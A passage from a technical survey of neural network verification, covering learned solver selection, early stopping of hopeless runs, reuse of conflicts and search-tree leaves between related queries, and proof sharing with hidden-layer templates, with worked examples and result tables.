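The first three steps happen once, and the last two happen for every new query.

1. Run every solver on a set of training queries under the same time limit, and record the running times and answers.
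2. Compute a list of numbers, called features, that describe each query's network, input region and property.
3. Train a model to predict each solver's running time from the features, or to predict directly which solver will be fastest.
4. For a new query, compute the features, then run the solver with the shortest predicted time or divide the time among several.
5. If none of them finishes, switch to a fallback, usually the solver with the best total on the training queries.

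A wrong choice only wastes time, since the answer still comes from a sound solver. But it can use up the whole time limit, so the selector has to reserve time for the fallback. SATzilla, a selector for Boolean satisfiability, runs a few solvers briefly before computing any features, so it can skip that computation on easy queries.

A selector needs to beat the single best solver, the one with the best total over all queries. The virtual best solver shows the most it could achieve. The closed gap measures where it falls between the two:

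closed gap = (T_single − T_selector)/(T_single − T_virtual).

A perfect selector has a closed gap of 1. One that only matches the single best solver scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. In the earlier example with solvers A, B and C, the single best solver is A, which takes 185 seconds, and the virtual best solver takes 50 seconds. Suppose a selector picks the fastest solver for three of the queries but A for query 3, and computing the features takes 2 seconds per query. Its total is 103 seconds and its closed gap is 0.61. If it instead picked B, which times out on query 3, its total would be 143 seconds and its closed gap 0.31.

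### Useful features

Good features are quick to compute and related to a query's difficulty. Most of the features in the table come from *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025), a study of when to give up on a query.

| Feature | What it indicates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Network size, layer types, number of varying inputs | Scale, and which solvers can load the network | Almost none |
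| Difference between the two highest class scores on the original input | How close the input is to another class | One run of the network |
| The same difference on the best input found by a failed attack | How close the solver came to a counterexample | A short counterexample search |
| Output bounds and number of unstable neurons | Distance from a proof, and the greatest possible tree depth | One bound propagation |
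| Open and closed sub-queries, tree depth, current output bound | Progress of the search | Several seconds of solving |

Many verifiers already run an attack and compute bounds, so these features take almost no extra time if the same verifier goes on to solve the query. If the selector picks another solver, the time spent computing them is added to the total. For a query that takes half a second to solve, even two seconds of feature computation makes the whole run slower.

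### Goose

*Goose* (Scott, Pan and colleagues, 2022) describes a selector that can call 14 procedures. Six are complete: nnenum, Marabou's Reluplex procedure, and four that translate the query for a general-purpose solver (Gurobi, SCIP, cvc5 or z3). The other eight are incomplete: two versions of a gradient-based counterexample search, two versions of random testing, and four that combine bound propagation with Gurobi or SCIP.

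For training, Scott and colleagues generated 10,000 random queries and ran each of the 14 procedures on every query for up to 30 seconds, which takes at most 49 days of CPU time. Goose uses about 500 features, some of which encode the procedure, so a single neural network can predict the running times of all 14. The short limit reduces the CPU time needed, but a solver that needs 31 seconds gets the same PAR-2 score of 60 as one that would never finish, so the model can't learn to distinguish them.

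Goose first splits a new query into sub-queries, one for each forbidden output. For an image of a handwritten 3, the output is forbidden if any of the nine other digits scores higher, so there are nine sub-queries. The model also estimates how likely each sub-query is to be SAT, and Goose starts with the most likely one.

Goose then divides the time among the procedures. If the model predicts x_j for procedure j, that procedure's share is

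exp(−x_j) / (exp(−x_1) + ... + exp(−x_14)).

The model predicts the logarithm of the PAR-2 score. If Goose puts these logarithms directly into the formula, each procedure's share of the round is inversely proportional to its predicted time. For three procedures with predictions of 10, 20 and 40 seconds, a 70-second round would give them 40, 20 and 10 seconds. The first gets four times its predicted time, and the others still get some time in case the prediction is wrong. If the formula used the predicted times in seconds instead, the first would get over 99.99% of the round.

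If any sub-query is still open, Goose starts another round with an exponentially longer time limit. Scott and colleagues chose this scheme because running times are usually either very short or very long. The exponential growth also limits the time spent on earlier rounds. If the limits double from one second, all the rounds before a 64-second round take 63 seconds in total.

On more than 800 queries from the 2021 competition, Goose's total PAR-2 score was 42,917, where lower is better. This was 47.3% lower than the score of the competition winner, α,β-CROWN, which was 81,456. Marabou and nnenum, whose methods Goose uses, scored 285,863 and 333,131.

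The comparison was fair in some important ways. The solvers ran on the same queries, and Goose used a type of cloud machine that the competition allowed. The training queries came from a separate generator, so the model was not trained on the test queries. Goose also could not pass queries to the winner, α,β-CROWN, which was not one of its 14 procedures, though both used the same bound propagation library.

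But the result does not show that prediction caused the improvement. Goose combines learned selection, ordering by the chance of SAT, and growing time limits, and Scott and colleagues did not test these separately or compare Goose with a fixed schedule that runs the same procedures in the same order on every query. Such a schedule could do well, because the incomplete procedures were especially effective in Goose's first round, and SuperSimple, which relies on the same kinds of method, solved 46% of the main-track queries in 2026. Goose can also tolerate poor predictions, since every procedure gets some time and the limits keep growing. Measuring the value of selection would require the scores of the best single procedure and of the virtual best solver among the 14, and Scott and colleagues report neither.

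Goose also appeared a year after the competition, so its developers could adapt their software to queries that were already public, even though they trained the model on other queries.

### Selecting among solver settings

*Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification* (Kareem, 2023) did compare a selector with both baselines, and the result was negative. The selector chose among four Gurobi settings, including the default, from the portfolio that König, Hoos and van Rijn built with Hydra. The queries covered 10,000 MNIST images on one robustly trained network, with a limit of 9,600 seconds each.

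Kareem computed features of the mixed-integer program with two tools, one based on the solver CPLEX, which gave 121 features, and one based on SCIP, which gave 1,966. Removing constant and duplicate features left 81 and 363, respectively. Counting variables and constraints takes almost no time, but other features require the tool to simplify the program or begin solving it. AutoFolio, which automatically picks and tunes a selection method, then built the selector, with 48 hours for tuning.

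| Method | Mean PAR10 (CPU s) | Closed gap |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual best solver | 14,831 | 1 |
| AutoFolio given the true running times | 14,841 | 0.994 |
| Single best setting | 16,483 | 0 |
| AutoFolio, cleaned CPLEX features | 16,503 | −0.012 |
| AutoFolio, SCIP features | 16,554 | −0.043 |
| AutoFolio, all CPLEX features | 16,610 | −0.077 |

Every selector that used ordinary features did slightly worse than always using the single best setting. Ignoring the time needed to compute the features did not help. With all the CPLEX features, AutoFolio picked the fastest setting for 31% of queries, while always picking the setting that was most often fastest would have been right for 33%. When Kareem gave AutoFolio the true running times as features, it closed almost the entire gap between the single best setting and a perfect choice for each query, so the software worked but the ordinary features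 were not informative enough.

The possible gain was also small, since perfect selection would have lowered the mean score by only 10%. About nine tenths of that reduction would have come from roughly 150 queries that the single best setting failed to solve and another setting solved. The selector had to find them among 10,000 queries about the same network. Kareem suggests that the four settings may have been too similar and proposes selecting among different verifiers instead.

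The features were much better at predicting whether a query was SAT or UNSAT. With timeouts excluded, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, was 98% accurate for the default setting, compared with about 89% for always guessing UNSAT. Such a prediction could be used to choose whether a solver spends its first minute looking for a counterexample or computing bounds, but it can't replace a proof.

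### Stopping hopeless runs early

Exact running times are hard to predict even after a solver has started. Kaulen and colleagues let each verifier run for 10 seconds, then predicted its total time with a random forest. For α,β-CROWN on two fully connected MNIST networks, the predictions explained 87% and 88% of the variation in running times. On some other benchmarks, the predictions were worse than always predicting the average running time. König concludes that precise predictions for unseen queries seem impossible, but that timeouts are predictable.

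Kaulen and colleagues' method predicts only whether a run will finish within its time limit, which was 600 seconds in their experiments. Every 10 seconds, it reads the features and estimates the probability of a timeout, using a separate random forest for each checkpoint. If the estimate exceeds a threshold θ, the method stops the run and returns "unknown". Stopping early can lose an answer that the solver would have found, but it can't produce a false proof.

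Kaulen and colleagues simulated the method using recorded runs of three verifiers on up to 11 benchmarks. The table totals their results for α,β-CROWN.

| Threshold θ | GPU hours | Time saved | Solvable queries lost (of 5,785) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 326 | – | 0 |
| 0.99 | 71 | 78% | 17 |
| 0.9 | 49 | 85% | 41 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 89% | 160 |

With θ at 0.99, VeriNet lost 18 of 4,558 solvable queries and the third verifier, Oval, lost 6 of 3,005. The average saving over all verifiers and benchmarks was 64%.

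For α,β-CROWN, lowering θ from 0.99 to 0.9 saved almost an hour of GPU time for each additional query lost. That trade-off may be acceptable for a rough estimate of a network's robustness. Lowering θ further to 0.5 saved only seven minutes per additional query lost, less than the 10 minutes that a full run can take.

Ten of the 17 queries lost at 0.99 came from one small convolutional network on which only one query in 980 had timed out. The random forests had almost no timeouts to train on, and stopping early could save hardly any time. It makes sense to turn early stopping off when timeouts are this rare.

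The savings also exclude the time spent collecting the training data. Each test used four fifths of the queries for training, and those had to run until they finished or reached the limit. Training a random forest then took less than a quarter of a second. The method is therefore worthwhile when many similar queries will follow or when suitable logs already exist.

For α,β-CROWN, the most useful features were the number of sub-queries created, the number bounded, and the current output bound. Bounds computed before the first split helped mainly at early checkpoints. The number of unstable neurons did not help much, probably because 600 seconds was too short to explore the whole tree.

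König suggests using timeout prediction for selection as well, by starting several verifiers and stopping those that, judging by their progress so far, will probably time out. But the verifiers in the study used settings tailored to the benchmarks and did not complement one another enough for selection to help much.

### Unfamiliar networks

The main risk is training a selector on one family of networks and using it on another. A selector trained on the small ACAS Xu networks may learn rules that are useless for an image classifier with thousands of inputs.

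Splitting the queries at random into training and test sets hides this problem, because queries about the same network end up in both. Suppose benchmarks X and Y are equally large, and solver A takes 10 seconds on every query in X and 100 on every query in Y, while solver B does the reverse. A selector that only recognises the network averages 10 seconds in a random test, compared with 55 for either solver alone. On a third benchmark, whose networks resemble those in X but suit B, the same selector would pick A and might average 100 seconds.

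To detect this, an evaluator can train the selector on all benchmarks except one, test it on the one left out, and repeat for each benchmark. The single best solver used as the baseline must also be chosen using only the training benchmarks, as must any features or settings. Related benchmarks, such as the three based on ACAS Xu in the 2026 competition, belong on the same side of the split. The results should be reported for each benchmark, since a good average can hide one very bad result.

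Kareem used only one network, and Kaulen and colleagues trained and tested separately on each benchmark, so neither study shows whether the predictions transfer. Scott and colleagues did test Goose on queries from a different source than its training data, but they included no baseline that ignores the predictions, so their result can't show whether the predictions were still useful.

A simple safeguard is to compare each new query's features with the range seen in training. If the network is much larger than any in the training set, the selector should go straight to the fallback. Running all the solvers on a small random sample of new queries will also show whether the selector's choices are getting worse.

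### Selectors for current solvers

No selector published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have been tested against current neural network verifiers. Judging by the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues published, none of the 13 entrants in 2026 used a learned per-query selector. Some use simpler rules. PyRAT can split on inputs for small networks and on neurons for larger ReLU networks, and NNV's developers tailor its approach to each benchmark.

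*Learning to Split* trains a model to choose the next split within a single verifier. *MFH* (2025) learns to choose among verification algorithms, but for ordinary software.

A fixed schedule is probably a better starting point than a learned selector. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-Aware Vs Global ReLU Selection*, run α,β-CROWN with a short time limit to solve the easier queries, then give the rest to a mixed-integer method that treats only selected neurons exactly. This reduced the number of undecided queries by up to 40%, leaving 8% to 15% undecided. Average running times were 46 to 417 seconds per query.

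The 2026 competition results would be good for testing a selector because they cover 24 main-track benchmarks, each of which could be held out in turn. However, α,β-CROWN alone correctly answered all but about 6% of the main-track queries, so a selector could solve few extra ones. Selection may be more useful on networks for which nobody has tuned a verifier, but suitable training data is also hardest to find for those networks.

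## Reusing the search between queries on the same network

A selector chooses a solver for each query, but that solver still starts from scratch. When a task involves many related queries about one network, the solver may prove the same facts repeatedly.

Finding the largest safe change to an input is one such task. The usual method is a binary search over the radius, which is the most any input value may change. An UNSAT answer at one radius raises the lower limit on the safe radius, and a SAT answer lowers the upper limit. Narrowing an interval of width 0.4 to 0.001 takes nine queries, and those near the largest safe radius tend to be the hardest. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 798 queries at different radii on three small MNIST networks, using a general-purpose mixed-integer solver. Of these, 474 reached the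 one-hour limit, many near the radius where the answer changes.

Explaining a prediction can take far more queries. A sufficient explanation is a set of input features, such as pixels, whose values guarantee the predicted class under any allowed change to the other features. The set is minimal if removing any one feature breaks this guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes how checking one set takes a single query, but finding a minimal set takes many. Testing the pixels of an MNIST image one at a time takes 784 queries.

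Splitting on inputs also produces related queries, since each half asks the original question about a smaller region.

### When an earlier result stays valid

Elsaleh and colleagues call a query a refinement of an earlier one if both are about the same network and the new input region and forbidden outputs lie within the earlier ones. If X is the input region and Y is the set of forbidden outputs, query 2 refines query 1 when

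X2 ⊆ X1 and Y2 ⊆ Y1.

A conflict clause records an impossible combination of phases, meaning that no input in the query's region has all those phases and also produces a forbidden output. Every conflict clause for a query is also valid for its refinements.

Suppose a clause held for query 1 but failed for query 2. Then some input in X2 would have all the recorded phases and an output in Y2. That input is also in X1, its output is in Y1, and its phases are the same because the network is the same. This contradicts the solver's proof that query 1 has no such input.

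By the same argument, every refinement of an UNSAT query is UNSAT and needs no search. Useful conflicts therefore come from queries that ended in SAT or ran out of time. The solver had usually proved some branches of these queries UNSAT before it stopped, and those proofs remain valid.

### The safe radius of a small network

This example uses the two hidden neurons from before, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), but the output is now y = h1 + h2/2 and must not exceed 1.5. Each input starts at zero and may change by at most r.

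Suppose that at r = 1 the solver splits on h1 and tries the inactive side first. On that side y = h2/2, which is at most 1, so the solver records "h1 inactive" as a conflict. On the active side it finds the input x1 = 1, x2 = 1, where y = 2, and answers SAT.

The next query has r = 0.7. Its region lies within the earlier one and the forbidden outputs are unchanged, so the conflict is still valid. The table compares a search from scratch with one that reuses the conflict.

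| Fixed phases | Upper bound on y | From scratch | With the inherited conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.75 | open, split on h1 | open, fix h1 as active, split on h2 |
| h1 inactive | 0.7 | proved | skipped |
| h1 active | 1.75 | open, split on h2 | skipped |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | 1.4 | proved | proved |
| h1 active, h2 active | 1.4 | proved | proved |
| Nodes bounded | | 5 | 3 |

The saving depends on the order of splits. A solver that splits on h2 first needs only three nodes even from scratch, because both sides then have a bound of 1.4. An inherited conflict helps most when the solver would otherwise split poorly.

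Carrying conflicts in the wrong direction can produce a false proof. At r = 0.7, the solver also proves that "h1 active" is impossible. If it loaded this fact into a query at r = 0.8, along with the conflict from r = 1, h1 would have no possible phase left and the solver would return UNSAT. The correct answer is SAT, because x1 = x2 = 0.8 gives the forbidden output y = 1.6.

Reusing a conflict after the forbidden outputs change can lead to a false proof, as can reusing phases fixed by iterative propagation. If the second query forbade y > 0.5 instead, the input x1 = 0.7, x2 = −0.7 would be a counterexample with h1 inactive, and the solver would miss it because of the old conflict.

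### Searching with inherited conflicts

Elsaleh and colleagues added conflict reuse to Marabou. They store the conflicts in CaDiCaL, a solver for Boolean satisfiability, which treats each neuron's phase as a true-or-false variable. The procedure is as follows:

1. Before the search, load into an empty Boolean solver the conflicts from the earlier queries that the new one refines.
2. At each node, run bound propagation as usual. If this closes the node, record the phases on the path to it as a new conflict, unless the store already has a conflict made up of some of those phases.
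3. If the node is still open, give the Boolean solver all the phases fixed so far, whether by splits or by bounds.
4. If these phases contradict the stored conflicts, close the node. If they match all but one phase of a conflict, fix the remaining neuron in the opposite phase.
5. If the node is still open, split on an unstable neuron and continue.

Verifiers recorded conflict clauses within a single query before any kept them for later queries. Duong and colleagues found that using conflict clauses and restarts together within a query let NeuralSAT verify 53% more problems on one hard benchmark.

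Short conflicts are more useful than long ones, because a conflict of 20 phases has no effect until 19 of them occur together. However, Elsaleh and colleagues record the whole path to a closed node, including phases that the proof did not need. In the example, a solver that split on h2 first at r = 1 could record "h2 active, h1 inactive", although "h1 inactive" was enough. The longer conflict would not fix any phase at the root of the next query.

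Two other methods produce shorter conflicts, but so far they have been used only within single queries. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) extracts the conflicts from proofs. When Marabou closes a node, it can give a weighted sum of constraints that leads to a contradiction. PICID traces the bounds in that sum back to the splits they depend on and leaves the other splits out of the conflict. On UNSAT queries that all the compared versions of Marabou and PICID solved, PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as a version of Marabou that produced proofs in the same format.

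In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) temporarily fix each unstable neuron in each phase and record which other phases follow. Each result is a conflict of one or two phases, which the solver can also use to shorten longer conflicts. Adding this to PICID raised the number of UNSAT answers on MNIST from 102 to 137. Davis and Wu propose reusing these conflicts between queries and describe them as facts about a network and an input region. But if a conflict's proof used the forbidden outputs, reusing it also requires the new query's forbidden outputs to lie within the old query's.

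### Gains on three tasks

Elsaleh and colleagues compared Marabou with and without inherited conflicts on three tasks. In the table, a propagation means that an inherited conflict closed a node or fixed a phase. Times, sizes and counts are averages per task.

| | Safe radius | Input splitting | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks compared | 1,000 | 491 | 70 |
| Solved from scratch | 160 | 489 | – |
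| Solved with reuse | 185 | 491 | – |
| Time from scratch (s) | 315.6 | 84.1 | – |
| Time with reuse (s) | 233.5 | 43.9 | – |
| Speedup | 1.35 | 1.92 | – |
| Explanation size from scratch | – | – | 848.5 |
| Explanation size with reuse | – | – | 844.2 |
| Conflicts recorded | 107.4 | 7.9 | 92.1 |
| Propagations | 8.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

**Safe radius.** Each task was to find the safe radius of one MNIST image to within 0.001, on a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. A counterexample lowered the upper limit on the radius to its distance from the image, which could be less than the radius tested. After a timeout, the search tried a different radius without changing the upper or lower limit. Each query inherited conflicts from all earlier queries at larger radii. Reusing conflicts solved 25 more tasks, but more than 80% remained unsolved with or without it.

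**Input splitting.** These queries came from training a certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. The certificate is a neural network meant to show that the spacecraft reaches its target and avoids unsafe states. A verifier checks each version, and any counterexamples go back into the training data. Marabou first tried each query for five seconds. After a timeout, it halved the widest input range and gave each half 1.5 times as long, with a total limit of 1,200 seconds per query.

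This is similar to Split-and-Conquer, except that a timeout no longer wastes all the work done before it, because the solver reuses the conflicts from the failed attempt in both halves. It can also reuse conflicts found in one half when solving that half's own parts, but not when solving the other half, whose region lies outside the first.

The training run produced 680 queries, but Elsaleh and colleagues excluded 189 that Marabou solved without splitting. Each excluded query took at most about five seconds, so including them would lower the speedup only to about 1.88.

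Surprisingly, fewer than two propagations per task nearly halved the running time. A single propagation near the root can remove a large part of the search tree, and finishing just before a time limit avoids two more attempts with longer limits. But Elsaleh and colleagues also changed Marabou to keep the encoded network in memory between queries. If only the version with reuse did this, some of the speedup came from that change and not from the conflicts. Running that version with an empty conflict store would separate the two effects.

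**Explanations.** This task used a convolutional network that classifies traffic signs. The procedure lets a group of pixels vary and checks whether the prediction can change. If the answer is UNSAT, those pixels stay free. If the answer is SAT or the query times out, the procedure tries a smaller group, so the new query refines the previous one and can inherit its conflicts. After an UNSAT answer, the next query frees other pixels, so it is not a refinement.

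The comparison covers only the 70 of 1,000 images (7%) that produced conflicts in a query that ended in SAT or a timeout. With reuse, the final explanations were about 0.5% smaller. The main benefit was speed, which is useful to someone who plans to stop early. The two versions were about level for the first 20 seconds, with the baseline sometimes slightly ahead, but after that the version with reuse tended to reach small explanations sooner.

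The gains may be smaller in verifiers that look for counterexamples before splitting. Davis and Wu report that on four image benchmarks, α,β-CROWN found all 307 of its SAT answers before splitting. Those queries would produce no conflicts, so later queries could reuse conflicts only from queries that timed out. Elsaleh and colleagues state that their method works with any branch-and-bound verifier, but they tested it only in Marabou.

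### Starting from the old leaves

Conflicts from one query can be reused only in a narrower one, but many explanation methods widen the region by letting one more pixel vary after each UNSAT answer. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* describes FaVeX, which saves the leaves of the search tree instead of conflicts. The next search starts with these leaves as its open list, skipping the root and the splits that led to them. The idea comes from IVAN, which reuses search trees after a network's weights change.

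The solver can start a new query from the saved leaves, which still cover the whole query because each split includes both phases of a neuron whatever the input region. But the bounds may have changed, so the solver must bound every leaf again and split any that the new bounds don't prove.

In the example, the search from scratch at r = 0.7 ended with three leaves. Suppose the next query has r = 0.72. No conflict carries over from r = 0.7, because the region is now larger. If the solver started from scratch, it would again bound five nodes. If it starts from the three old leaves, it bounds only those three nodes, gets bounds of 0.72, 1.44 and 1.44, and finishes.

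If the new search would have built the same tree, leaf reuse saves just under half of the bounding steps, because a tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes. It can also add work. At r = 0.5, the root bound is only 1.25, and the solver needs one step from the root but three from the old leaves.

The developers compared running times with and without leaf reuse, leaving out FaVeX's other improvements. The table gives the average time per image.

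| Network and dataset | Images | Without leaf reuse (s) | With leaf reuse (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, traffic signs | 100 | 476.6 | 275.5 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 197.6 | 110.9 |
| 3-layer convolutional, MNIST | 10 | 1,026.7 | 1,040.8 |
| 3-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1,367.3 | 1,374.4 |
| 7-layer convolutional, MNIST | 3 | 9,165.1 | 9,116.1 |
| 7-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 8,284.1 | 8,231.0 |

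The speedups were 1.73 and 1.78 on the fully connected networks, which had only 100 ReLUs. Leaf reuse made almost no difference on the convolutional networks, which had up to about 230,000 ReLUs. According to the developers, a split that helped one query is unlikely to help the next when there are so many neurons to choose from.

FaVeX discards the old leaves when their number exceeds a set limit. With all its improvements turned on, it took 613 seconds per MNIST image on the three-layer network with a limit of 25 leaves, and 786 seconds with no limit. On the small traffic sign network, however, it took 41 seconds with a limit of 25 and 29 seconds with a limit of 500. When testing pixels one at a time, FaVeX also discards the leaves after a timeout, since a tree that was too large for one query is likely to be too large for the next.

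### Reusing a near miss

On the small networks, FaVeX gained more from reusing a single input. Each counterexample search ends with the input that came closest to changing the prediction. For the next query, FaVeX keeps the earlier pixels at that input's values and varies only the newly added ones, searching from 128 starting points in parallel.

Adding this to leaf reuse cut the average time from 275.5 to 55.4 seconds on traffic signs and from 110.9 to 25.1 seconds on CIFAR-10. On the seven-layer network, it cut the time for MNIST from 9,116 to 5,407 seconds but did not help on CIFAR-10. Neither query has to be a refinement of the other, because running the network on the new point shows whether it is a genuine counterexample.

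### Choosing what to save

The relation between consecutive queries determines what a solver can reuse. Conflicts work when the region shrinks and the forbidden outputs stay the same or shrink too. Leaves work better when the region grows or moves, particularly on small networks. A solver can save both and delete any leaf that contains an inherited conflict, though neither Elsaleh and colleagues nor FaVeX's developers tested this combination. Other methods save proved regions at a hidden layer or the internal state of a mixed-integer solver.

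Each saved conflict needs a record of its network, input region and forbidden outputs, so the program can check for refinement before loading it. The neuron numbering must also match. Solvers often simplify a network before the search, and if a different simplification assigns a neuron's number to another neuron, the conflict becomes false. PICID avoids this problem in parallel runs by simplifying the network only once, before it splits the query.

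Numerical errors can do more harm when a solver reuses conflicts in later queries. On one query, PICID wrongly returned UNSAT where Marabou returned SAT, possibly because of rounding. A false conflict in a shared store could cause the same kind of error in every later query that loads it.

Sharing conflicts is more complicated in parallel solving. If a worker handles the part where h1 is active, its conflicts must include "h1 active" before workers on other parts can use them. If the parts come from input splits, a conflict holds only within its own part unless the solver proves it for the whole region. PICID's workers don't share conflicts, so several may learn the same one. On the UNSAT queries in the comparison above, its parallel version with 16 cores was only 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast as the ordinary version. Repeated learning may be part of the reason, but those queries were also relatively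 easy, so there was less to gain from splitting them.

Logging how many propagations the inherited conflicts cause in each query, and how near the root these occur, shows whether the conflicts are helping the search. If there are almost none after a few dozen queries, the conflicts are probably too long or the queries too different, and storing the conflicts only adds overhead.

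## Reusing verified hidden-layer regions

Inherited conflicts and saved leaves shorten a search, but bound propagation alone proves many queries without one. A task may contain thousands of such queries, and templates shorten their bound propagation. A template is a set of values at a hidden layer that a verifier has already proved to lead only to allowed outputs. If all of a later query's values at that layer fall inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

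Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues introduced this method, which they call proof sharing, in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2022, first posted in 2021). *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) examines when it fails.

### How a template works

The two-neuron network from earlier has h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2, and the property is y ≤ 2.5. The verifier first proves the query in which both inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Each neuron then outputs between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. Because the property allows y up to 2.5, the verifier can widen the box of hidden values until each upper limit reaches 1.25, and it uses this wider box as the template.

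In the next query, x1 lies between 0 and 0.9 and x2 between −0.3 and 0.3. Both sums lie between −0.3 and 1.2, so each neuron outputs between 0 and 1.2. These outputs are inside the template, so the verifier proves the property without bounding y. Because x1 now reaches 0.9, the query is not a refinement of the first one, and conflict reuse would not apply.

In a third query, both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. Here h1 can reach 2, which is outside the template, so the verifier continues as usual. It finds that h2 is at most 0.5 and proves y ≤ 2.5. The failed match added only the time needed for the comparison.

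The method is sound for two reasons:

1. The computed box contains every hidden value that the query's inputs can produce, so if the box is inside the template, all those values are too.
2. The remaining layers send every point of the template to an allowed output, so no input of the query produces a forbidden one.

Neither step depends on how the verifier found the template, so the verifier can use any heuristic to find one. But a template is valid only for the forbidden outputs and later layers it was proved with. A template proved for images of a 3 can't be reused for images of a 7, and if the network changes, the verifier must prove the template again.

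Fischer and colleagues make a template for an image as follows:

1. Search for the largest ε such that the verifier can still prove the prediction when every pixel changes by up to ε.
2. Propagate that region to layer k and take the smallest box around the result.
3. Search for the largest factor by which the box can grow around its centre while the remaining layers still prove the property.

The verifier, DeepZ, propagates zonotopes, which encode linear relations between neurons. A box drops those relations and so includes corners outside the zonotope. These may make the property unprovable until the box shrinks, so the factor in step 3 can be below 1. Boxes are still the practical choice because checking whether one contains another takes only two comparisons per neuron.

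Templates mainly speed up incomplete bounding. If a query matches no template, DeepZ finishes the propagation and gives the same answer as it would without templates. If that answer is "unknown", the query needs splitting or a complete solver, and templates do not shorten that search. Fischer and colleagues note that templates proved by a more precise verifier could settle some queries that the ordinary bounds can't, but they left this to future work.

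### Patches and rotations

In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels in one small square arbitrarily. Proving a 28 × 28 MNIST image safe from every 2 × 2 patch takes 729 queries, one for each position, and a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image takes 961. The template comes from a region where every pixel can change slightly. Neither kind of region contains the other at the input, but the template often contains the patch query's values at the hidden layers. Fischer and colleagues suggest this happens because bounds get looser with depth, which makes containment more likely, and because later layers discard details that don't affect the class.

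The experiments used one template per image on networks with seven layers of 200 neurons. The times are averages per image and include making the template.

| Template layer | MNIST: queries matched | MNIST: time (s) | CIFAR-10: queries matched | CIFAR-10: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 2.10 | – | 3.27 |
| 1 | 18.6% | 1.94 | 0.1% | 2.98 |
| 2 | 85.6% | 1.15 | 27.1% | 2.53 |
| 3 | 94.1% | 1.22 | 33.7% | 2.32 |
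| 4 | 95.2% | 1.41 | 34.4% | 2.47 |

The match rate hardly rises after layer 3, while each later layer leaves less work to skip. On CIFAR-10, DeepZ could prove only 42.2% of the patch queries, which limits the number of possible matches. The template in the first CIFAR-10 row matches only one query in a thousand, which can't make the run 9% faster, so some of the measured gain on CIFAR-10 probably has another cause.

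Templates at both layers 2 and 3 gave speedups of 1.9 and 2.0 on two MNIST networks and 1.3 and 1.2 on two CIFAR-10 networks. Increasing the number of templates to four, one for each quarter of the image, raised the MNIST match rate from 94.1% to 95.0% but increased the time from 1.11 to 3.49 seconds, longer than the 2.14 seconds without templates.

The other setting combined rotations of up to 2 degrees with small changes in contrast and brightness. The full range is too wide for precise bounds, so the verifier splits it into smaller ranges. Das and colleagues count 64 queries for the coarsest split and 1,000 for the finest. The finest split raised the share of verified images from 73% to 95%, and the speedup from templates rose from 1.6x to 2.9x. At that split, templates reduced the time per image from 38.5 seconds to 13.4.

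### The cost model

Das and colleagues use a simple model to predict when templates save time. Fischer and colleagues had given an equivalent formula, but the newer version separates the savings from the overheads. It uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | Number of layers in the network |
| k | Layer where the templates are |
| r | Number of queries |
| m | Number of templates |
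| ν | Time to propagate one query through one layer |
| λ | Time to make one template, as a multiple of one full propagation Lν |
| η | Time to compare one query with one template |
| ρ | Fraction of queries that match a template |

Without templates, the total time is rLν. With templates, the verifier spends λmLν making them. Each query then takes kν to reach layer k and ηm for the comparisons, and the fraction 1 − ρ that don't match take another (L − k)ν. The total is

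λmLν + r·[kν + ηm + (1 − ρ)(L − k)ν].

Dividing by rLν gives the new time as a fraction of the old:

1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L.

The speedup is the reciprocal:

S = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L).

Fischer and colleagues' timings for MNIST patches give roughly λ = 20, ν = 0.4 milliseconds and η = 0.07 milliseconds. The table uses these values with L = 7, k = 2 and m = 1.

| Case | Making templates, λm/r | Comparing, ηm/(Lν) | Saving, ρ(L − k)/L | Speedup |
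|---|---|---|---|---|
| 729 queries, 85.6% match | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.611 | 2.27 |
| 729 queries, 0.5% match | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.95 |
| 20 queries, 85.6% match | 1.000 | 0.025 | 0.611 | 0.71 |

In the first case, the templates more than halve the time. In the second, almost nothing matches, so the overheads make the run about 5% longer. In the third, the match rate is very high, but making the template takes as long as solving all 20 queries. With that match rate, a template starts to save time at 35 queries.

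The measured speedup for the first case was 1.83, below the predicted 2.27. One reason is that the model assumes all layers take equally long, so the first two of the seven layers should take 29% of the propagation time, but they took about 34%. The model also fails to predict how badly four templates did, since at λ = 20 the three extra ones would have taken only about 0.2 seconds to make. It is therefore better to measure λ for the templates in use.

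Setting S = 1 gives the lowest match rate at which templates break even:

ρ_min = (λm/r + ηm/(Lν))·L/(L − k).

The break-even match rate is 7.3% for the 729 queries. For the 20 queries it is above 100%, so reuse would lose time even if every query matched. In this model, the speedup with every query matching and no overheads is L/k, which is 3.5 for a template at layer 2 of 7.

### Why some queries don't match

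A template's intervals are at least as wide as those of every query it covers, so a neuron that is unstable in any of those queries is also unstable in the template. Covering more queries can therefore add unstable neurons. Each unstable neuron adds relaxation error in the later layers, and if there are too many, the verifier can no longer prove the template.

For example, suppose there are 20 queries, and each leaves 10 of a layer's 200 neurons unstable. A template for all the queries needs only 10 unstable neurons if every query has the same 10, but it needs all 200 if no two queries share an unstable neuron, even though each query is easy by itself. More templates would help with matching, but making and checking them takes time.

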